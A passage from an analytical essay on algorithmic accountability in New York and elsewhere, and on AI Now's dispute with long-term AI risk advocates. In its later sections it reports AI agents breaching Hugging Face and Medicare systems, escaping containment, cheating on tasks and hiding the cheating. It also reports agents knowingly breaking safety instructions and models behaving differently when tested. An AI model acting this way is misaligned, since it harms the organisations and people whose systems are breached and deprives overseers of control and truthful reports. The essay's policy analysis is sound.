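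The task force had 18 months to recommend, among other things, how residents could get an explanation of an automated decision and what the city should do when a system discriminated. It spent much of its first autumn and winter trying to define "automated decision system". In April 2019, its chairs admitted to the council that the task force still had no agreed definition and had not reviewed any system the city used, although members from outside government had repeatedly asked to review some. The city did not plan to draw up a list of its systems, even for the task force. AI Now then published its own list, compiled from news reports and public documents.

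The shadow report is not neutral, because Richardson wrote it with a coalition that had campaigned on the issue and Whittaker had sat on the task force. But the official report confirms the shadow report's central complaint. The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) acknowledged that its members never agreed on a definition, because the law's wording could arguably cover internet searches and spreadsheets. It also described substantial work, including more than a dozen formal meetings, briefings from city agencies and over 400 recommendations from members, experts and the public.

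The task force proposed a central office to guide agencies and an internal process for assessing whether a system disproportionately harmed protected groups. Residents could contribute where this was legal and "operationally feasible." The process was close to an AIA, except that nobody outside government could force an assessment or block a system that did badly in one. The recommendations were also only advisory.

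Mayor Bill de Blasio responded by creating the post of algorithms officer. City Hall said the officer would make agencies' use of algorithms fair and transparent, while Richardson said the post let the mayor and the city "seem like they did something," according to Nextgov's *New York Just Set a ‘Dangerous Precedent’ on Algorithms, Experts Warn* (2019). Whittaker told WNYC, in *New York City Created A Task Force* (2019), that the city could have produced the report without a task force.

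The list eventually appeared. A week after the official report, council member Peter Koo introduced a bill requiring annual disclosure, which became Local Law 35. The fourth disclosure, the New York City Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), lists 86 tools that 19 of the 58 participating agencies reported for 2025, up from 55 a year earlier. The child welfare agency described a model that predicts which children under investigation are most likely to suffer severe harm. The agency uses the ranking to pick about 3,000 of some 50,000 investigations a year for an extra quality review. A parent can now learn that this model exists, which records it uses and that investigators don't see the scores. But the entry gives no error rate or comparison between racial groups, so she can't tell how well the model works or whether its accuracy differs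 by race.

The police department reported three tools. This could be correct under the city's criteria, which cover only tools that use machine learning or similar analysis, help to make decisions and materially affect the public. But according to the text on AGORA, a database of AI laws, the law also stops agencies from disclosing anything that would endanger public safety or interfere with an active investigation. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether three is the full number.

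In November 2025 the New York City Council passed the GUARD Act, at least the city's third attempt in six years to regulate its own algorithms, according to City & State New York (2025). The council's *City Council Establishes New AI Oversight Office, Other AI Initiatives* (2025) says the package creates an office to audit agencies' tools and investigate complaints, and sets mandatory standards for fairness testing and independent evaluation. The office must publish a list of the systems it has assessed before deployment. A year earlier, the New York Civil Liberties Union had opposed the bills as then drafted, saying they lacked clear requirements and covered too little, according to citymeetings.nyc's summary, *Testimony by Daniel Schwarz, Privacy and Technology Strategist* (2024).

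New York State followed in December 2025 with a law that requires government agencies to disclose their automated decision-making tools and assess their impact, according to LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S07599* (2025). On paper, the city and state now have much of what AI Now asked for in 2018. The council promised residents that the new office would investigate their complaints, but did not mention a right to block a system in its announcement.

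### National and European rules

Canada made assessments compulsory much earlier. Since April 2020, federal departments have had to complete a questionnaire before using a new automated decision system, and publish the result. The answers produce a score that places the system at one of four impact levels, ranging from brief, reversible effects to permanent ones. At the top two levels a human must make the final decision, and at the highest the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee, must approve the system. Kak and colleagues called the questionnaire a useful template. Its graded levels mean that a spell-checker doesn't face the same requirements as a fraud detector. But each department answers the questions about its own system, so an optimistic official can lower the safeguards that apply to it.

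The White House budget office issued rules in March 2024 for federal agencies' use of AI that affected people's rights or safety. Agencies had to assess such systems, test them in realistic conditions and consult affected groups. By December 2024, they had to stop using any system that did not comply, unless they obtained an extension or a waiver. The Trump administration replaced these rules in April 2025. It kept impact assessments, testing and appeals for what it called "high-impact" AI and gave agencies a year to comply, but dropped the explicit duty to look for and reduce algorithmic discrimination. Under both sets of rules, an agency's own chief AI officer could grant waivers.

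The EU's AI Act requires public bodies, and some private ones, to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. They must identify who could be harmed, describe the human oversight and notify a regulator of the results. They don't have to hold a public comment period, and police systems go into a part of the EU's register that the public can't see. The Act's list of high-risk police systems mostly concerns individuals, so software that forecasts crime by location probably wouldn't require an assessment, just as the ban doesn't cover it. The Act originally applied this duty from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it for most such systems, to December 2027 at the latest.

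### Paperwork and the power to enforce it

Reisman and colleagues had themselves warned that an AIA without oversight could become "a checkbox that agencies mark off and forget." The law professor Andrew Selbst examined this risk, mainly for companies, in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021). He expected many companies to treat assessments as a routine that protected them legally but changed little about their products. He still defended assessments because even imperfect ones would record how developers made and tested their decisions, and regulators could learn from those records how to write better rules. New York's list lends some support to his defense, since people can't ask for the error rate of a child welfare model unless they know it exists.

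AI Now became more doubtful of audits after Nill Sánchez had left. In *Algorithmic Accountability: Moving Beyond Audits* (2023), the institute argued that audits can reduce social harms to technical measurements and put the burden of finding problems on outsiders. It also feared that audits would distract governments from limiting what companies may do. These objections apply most strongly to audits that a company commissions of its own product, and less to the 2018 framework, which included public comment and a right to sue. However, governments have mostly adopted the assessment without the right to sue.

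Even when people have a right to complain, they may not use it. New York City has separate rules for employers that use automated tools in hiring. In a December 2025 audit, the state comptroller found that the responsible city department had received only two complaints about such tools, while auditors identified at least 17 potential cases of noncompliance among the companies examined, according to Hoodline (2026). The most likely explanation is that job applicants seldom know that software helped to reject them. A regulator that waits for complaints could easily conclude that employers are complying when they are not.

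Kak and colleagues proposed making participation easier by paying community members who serve on decision-making bodies and putting printed information in libraries. New York tried a small version of this in the summer of 2025, when the city held four sessions about its list of tools in Queens libraries. Between 10 and 30 people came to each. In response, the New York City Office of Technology & Innovation added questions to its form about how much each tool does on its own and how often agencies use it. The residents' comments improved the form, but residents had no say over whether an agency could keep using a tool.

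## Accountability for present harm compared with long-term AI risk and alignment

Nill Sánchez has made no known public statement about human extinction or about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their makers or users intend. Her testimony and press comments concerned software that police forces and employers were already using. They make her priorities clear but don't reveal her view of more capable AI, which she may also have thought dangerous. Her former colleagues have said far more on the subject, nearly all of it since 2023, when politicians and newspapers began to take long-term AI risk seriously. This is the danger that much more capable AI causes catastrophic or irreversible harm, including human extinction.

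### What AI Now has said about extinction

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, left Google and warned that AI could soon surpass humans and learn how to destroy them. Whittaker, by then president of the Signal Foundation, which runs a private messaging app, told Fast Company that Hinton's alarm was a distraction from more pressing threats. Hinton had called the concerns of Timnit Gebru, whom Google fired in 2020 over a paper on AI's harms to marginalized people, less "existentially serious" than his own. Whittaker was stunned that anyone would say this about harms that Black people, women and disabled people were already suffering. She also likened talk of extinction to ghost stories, according to OODA Loop.

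Part of this disagreement is about what a word means. Hinton meant threats to the species, while Whittaker meant threats to particular people's lives and livelihoods, such as Tammy Dobbs's loss of home care in Arkansas. The disagreement is also about who decides which danger comes first. Nature's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, an editorial that AI Now carries on its website, objected that doomsday talk let a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation.

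AI Now makes its fullest argument in *AI's False Gods* (2025), the opening chapter of its report *Artificial Power*. It argues that when companies announce that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work, is near, investors keep paying for data centers and governments have an excuse not to regulate the systems they already have. Engineers are also treated as knowing more about nursing and schools than nurses and parents do. In AI Now's view, warnings of extinction have much the same effect as the promises, because both present AI as all-powerful. A government that believes either will want the technology before its rivals get it. AI Now therefore concludes that the people most vocal about existential risk have done "as much to prop up and speed along industry development" as anyone.

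The chapter also made the technical claim that the AGI story hid how shallow existing models were, citing a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. That claim looks much weaker now. About a year later, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and an agent doesn't have to match humans at everything to do that. The political claim holds up better, since a company can profit from a danger even if the danger is real, but it applies much better to executives seeking investment than to a researcher who resigns.

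Jacob Coxon, who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives." Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, according to Franzen's *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026). Heidy Khlaaf, AI Now's chief AI scientist, called talk of such threats "fear-mongering." She was much more worried about unreliable AI in settings where a mistake can kill, according to the AI Now Institute. In WIRED that November, she distinguished real safety concerns from extinction claims she considered unsubstantiated, and pointed to established methods of risk assessment. Kate Brennan, the institute's senior director, took part in a New York Times discussion in October. The AI Now Institute's *Press* page says she turned it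 from abstract risk to the harms caused by companies "willing to gamble with our lives and our economy."

Coxon and AI Now described the companies in nearly the same words but disagree about what the companies are gambling with. Khlaaf appeals to risk assessment without claiming that AI is safe. In fields like aviation, a manufacturer has to show that its product is acceptably safe before anyone flies in it. By that standard, an AI company would need evidence for its reassurances, just as Hubinger would for his 10% figure.

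### The case for acting before the harm

Accountability mostly works after something has gone wrong. People who put long-term risk first reply that some failures would leave no courts to provide a remedy. If AI agents permanently escaped human control, or helped someone release an engineered pandemic, even a well-designed legal remedy would come too late.

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), more than 100 experts led by Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, described a dilemma for policymakers. Those who act early may impose rules that don't work, while those who wait for strong evidence may leave people exposed to preventable harm. In February 2026 the experts judged that existing systems could not yet escape control irrecoverably, but were improving at the skills this would take. Bengio said that some concerns had been "only theoretical until this year,"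 according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026). Since then researchers had seen early signs of deception, cheating and situational awareness, which includes a model's ability to tell when someone is testing it.

By September, Bengio was more urgent. He told the UN Security Council, in the speech published as *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, that AI agents had recently escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, launched coordinated cyberattacks and changed their answers to hide the cheating. The companies admitted that their products posed catastrophic risks, but had no convincing technical solution and said they were locked in a race. His warning depends on the trend of agents becoming more capable faster than anyone is learning to control them, not on any estimate of when AGI will arrive.

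Others support the same priority with a calculation. Suppose a policy lowers the chance of extinction by one hundredth of a percentage point. With eight billion people alive, it would save an expected 800,000 lives (0.0001 × 8,000,000,000), before counting future generations. By this calculation, almost every present harm looks minor, even Michigan's 40,000 false accusations of fraud. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) describes how the prospect of extinction "dwarfs the significance of all other problems."

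The 0.0001 figure is weak because nobody has measured how much any policy changes the risk, and a policy could increase it. If AI Now is right that warnings of extinction speed up the industry, a campaign of warnings could raise the risk, and the same multiplication would then give 800,000 additional expected deaths.

Present harms can also be irreversible. A court could restore Dobbs's hours but could not give back the years she had spent without them, and an appeal can't help a patient who has died after a system wrongly denied treatment. Society survives these failures and can learn from them, as it could not after extinction. That is a good reason to treat extinction as a special case, but a weaker reason to let an agency keep using a system already known to injure people.

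### How likely and how near

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports estimates of the chance of catastrophe that range from 10% or 20% to far higher. These are personal judgments, because AI has never caused an extinction and there is no past rate to work from, as an insurer has for house fires. Two experts can therefore see the same evidence and give figures a hundredfold apart.

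Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that they fell into two groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and another that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Most (78%) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence," the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Field took this as a reason to explain the ideas better, which would make sense if unfamiliarity causes the lack of concern, but people who are already worried may also read more about the subject.

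Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argued that the unknowns grow so quickly the further ahead one looks that planning for the far future of AI is impractical, and that people should debate remedies for known problems like facial recognition. In November 2025, *Humanity in the Age of AI*, which drew on Whittaker's work, still called existential risk a "speculative hypothesis" inflated by a financial bubble.

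The events of 2026 weaken this position without refuting it. In September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarized a brief on the Hugging Face breach. The panel, which the UN General Assembly set up and Bengio co-chairs, defined loss of control as when humans can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. It found that the breach combined a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel didn't predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable. That seems right. The breach shows that an agent can act against its instructions outside a laboratory exercise, which makes the "far future" argument hard to maintain. But it provides little evidence about whether such behavior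 would end in extinction, so it can't be used to decide whether Hubinger's 10% should be 1% or 30%.

### Bad institutions or bad aims

AI Now and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI partly agreed about the breach. According to AI Now, Khlaaf said that "ordinary security engineering" would have stopped the agents well before they reached Hugging Face's data. The panel accepted that OpenAI had overlooked basic security and called this the immediate lesson. But it thought the more serious problem was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do.

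Better security would have stopped these agents without changing what they were trying to do. Laboratories likewise contain dangerous viruses safely without altering them. But a virus can't learn how its containment works, and the panel worried that future agents would understand their safeguards and plan around them. Khlaaf's claim about this one breach may well be correct, but it doesn't establish that ordinary engineering will keep working as agents improve.

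Problems with institutions and problems with learned goals overlap. OpenAI chose the training methods as well as the security, so if its agents learned to cheat, the company still has to answer for it. Alignment alone can't solve the problem that occupied Nill Sánchez and her colleagues. The detention tool that ICE altered did exactly what the agency wanted, and a perfectly aligned scheduling program would do what the employer wanted. Accountability also depends on alignment, because a right to challenge a decision does little good if the agency that loses the case can't make its system follow the ruling.

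Both sides can cite an incident in Australia as support. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and the government didn't learn of it until September, according to Information Age's November article *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable."

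People who put accountability first would object most to the delay. For about three months, the government could neither demand an explanation nor warn anyone affected. A legal duty to report the breach promptly would have helped, whatever the cause. People who worry about long-term risk would care more about the agent's behavior than the small amount of damage, because the same behavior in a more capable system could do much greater harm. The delay also supports their concern, since if the government learned of a serious failure three months late, it might be able to do little about it. But the breach was recoverable, as AI Now would expect of a security failure, and one minor case can't show which kind of failure is more typical.

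### Law, refusal and technical research

People focused on accountability for present harm and people focused on long-term risk both ask for legal limits on AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* contains a call to ban superintelligence, AI that would far exceed human abilities. The signatories wanted the ban to last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely, and "strong public buy-in." Like AI Now's proposed moratorium on facial recognition, the proposed ban has no test for when its conditions are met.

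Khlaaf has argued that AI companies should face independent oversight and meaningful penalties, as aviation and banking do. Qinghua Lu, a member of the UN panel, likewise praised aviation and medicine for incident reporting and independent scrutiny, but doubted that such practices would be enough as agents become more autonomous.

Lu's doubt exposes a gap in AI Now's program. The outside testing that Reisman and colleagues proposed works for a benefits formula, which treats a claimant the same way whether or not an auditor is watching. A model that can detect that it is being tested may behave well during the audit and differently afterward. Independent oversight of such a model depends on technical research into how to catch this behavior, so AI Now has reason to want that research to succeed. The researchers in turn need law, because a company racing its competitors can find a fault in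 its model and still release the model.

A lawsuit filed in San Francisco on 12 November 2026 combined the two approaches. Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's report *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*. The nonprofits relied on California's laws against unfair business practices and cited company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

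The suit follows AI Now's method of taking named companies to court under ordinary business law, but it concerns the danger that Bengio and Hubinger describe. It also uses warnings of extinction as evidence against the companies selling AI, which AI Now did not anticipate in *Artificial Power*. AI Now had argued that such warnings helped to sell AI. If they were only marketing, this part of the case is much weaker.

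California's unfair competition law generally requires private plaintiffs to show that they have already lost money or property. A worker whom a company had cheated of wages could easily meet this requirement, but people trying to prevent a catastrophe would find it difficult. Existing law is better suited to harms that have already happened, and people who fear irreversible harms probably need new legislation.

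### Whether one danger takes attention from the other

Whittaker's claim that extinction talk is a distraction can be tested, at least in part. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, did so in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, published in PNAS in 2025 as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Throughout, participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

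This is good evidence that members of the public can worry about more than one danger at a time, but it doesn't settle whether institutions can do the same. A survey respondent can rate two dangers as serious without giving anything up, whereas a legislative committee that spends its spring on superintelligence has fewer hearings left for benefits software, and a foundation that funds work on one problem has less money for the other. Hoes and Gilardi also measured reactions to a few headlines, not the effects of years of coverage or of lobbying.

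AlgorithmWatch pointed out that the foundation Open Philanthropy had directed $336 million to AI safety research. This funding diverted money from work on present harms only if some of it would otherwise have gone there. Donors drawn to AI safety by fear of extinction might instead have funded pandemic research or malaria nets.

The evidence on lawmakers is mixed. In 2023, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated a warning about the "risk of extinction from AI" to the European Parliament (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, *AI going rogue?*, 2026). The AI Act that followed still restricted predictive policing and required assessments of fundamental rights. Those provisions were already well advanced, so this shows only that alarm about extinction didn't lead lawmakers to drop them. In the United States, the Trump administration has retreated from rules on algorithmic discrimination,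 probably more out of a general dislike of such rules than a preoccupation with superintelligence.

The panic about AI apocalypse has both taken up AI Now's time and given it an audience. According to the institute, its staff appeared in at least four articles or programs on the subject in the second half of September 2026. They could have spent that time on welfare or policing. In one of these appearances, Aya Ibrahim, a fellow at the institute, asked why the lawmakers who confidently oversee prescription drugs become so deferential about technology. Her question applies equally to scheduling software.

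### Attempts to join the two views

Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argued in a 2020 paper, *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, that the division between near-term and long-term concerns confuses several questions. Researchers may disagree about whether to study existing or much more advanced AI, immediate or distant effects, well-established or speculative problems, and moderate or extreme harms. An answer to one of these questions doesn't settle the others. For example, research on how today's facial recognition could entrench an authoritarian government for generations concerns present technology but an extreme and lasting effect.

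Their four distinctions help locate disagreements, and they describe Khlaaf's position well, since she cares about extreme harms but wants strong evidence for them. They don't determine how to divide a budget, because two people may accept all four and still disagree about whether the next grant should go to legal aid lawyers or to alignment research.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, published in 2025, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh proposed that existential risk from AI can accumulate, as manipulation, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights gradually weaken a society until a shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Most accounts instead describe a decisive catastrophe, in which a superintelligent system suddenly overpowers humanity. On Kasirzadeh's account, the harms that AI Now documents could be early stages of a catastrophe, and work on accountability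 would also reduce existential risk.

The Medicare breach shows how such a link might work, because a government that learns of failures months late is less able to handle a big one. But biased benefit decisions are a long way from irreversible collapse, and societies have recovered from severe injustice and economic ruin. Kasirzadeh's hypothesis needs evidence that AI harms reinforce one another and that recovery becomes impossible. Without it, almost any social problem could count as existential. Someone who expects a decisive catastrophe can also object that good courts and fair hiring would do little to stop it.

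Many people on the accountability side don't want their concerns to depend on a link to extinction. In 2023, Gebru and her coauthors Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell objected to an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. They agreed with some of its proposals, such as labeling synthetic media, but thought fearmongering about powerful digital minds overshadowed those proposals. They thought responsibility belonged to the people and companies that build and use the systems. They had reason to fear that the more dramatic danger would get most of the attention in a joint campaign.

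A narrower alliance may be easier to form. The Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* calls for company accountability and opposes both concentrated power and any race to superintelligence. Its supporters don't have to agree on the probability of extinction to want companies to answer for what their systems do. Prompt incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent access to models would serve both sides. They would still disagree about a system that works reliably, stays under control and helps its owner treat people unfairly. Alignment researchers could consider that system a success, while Nill Sánchez's colleagues would want to stop it.
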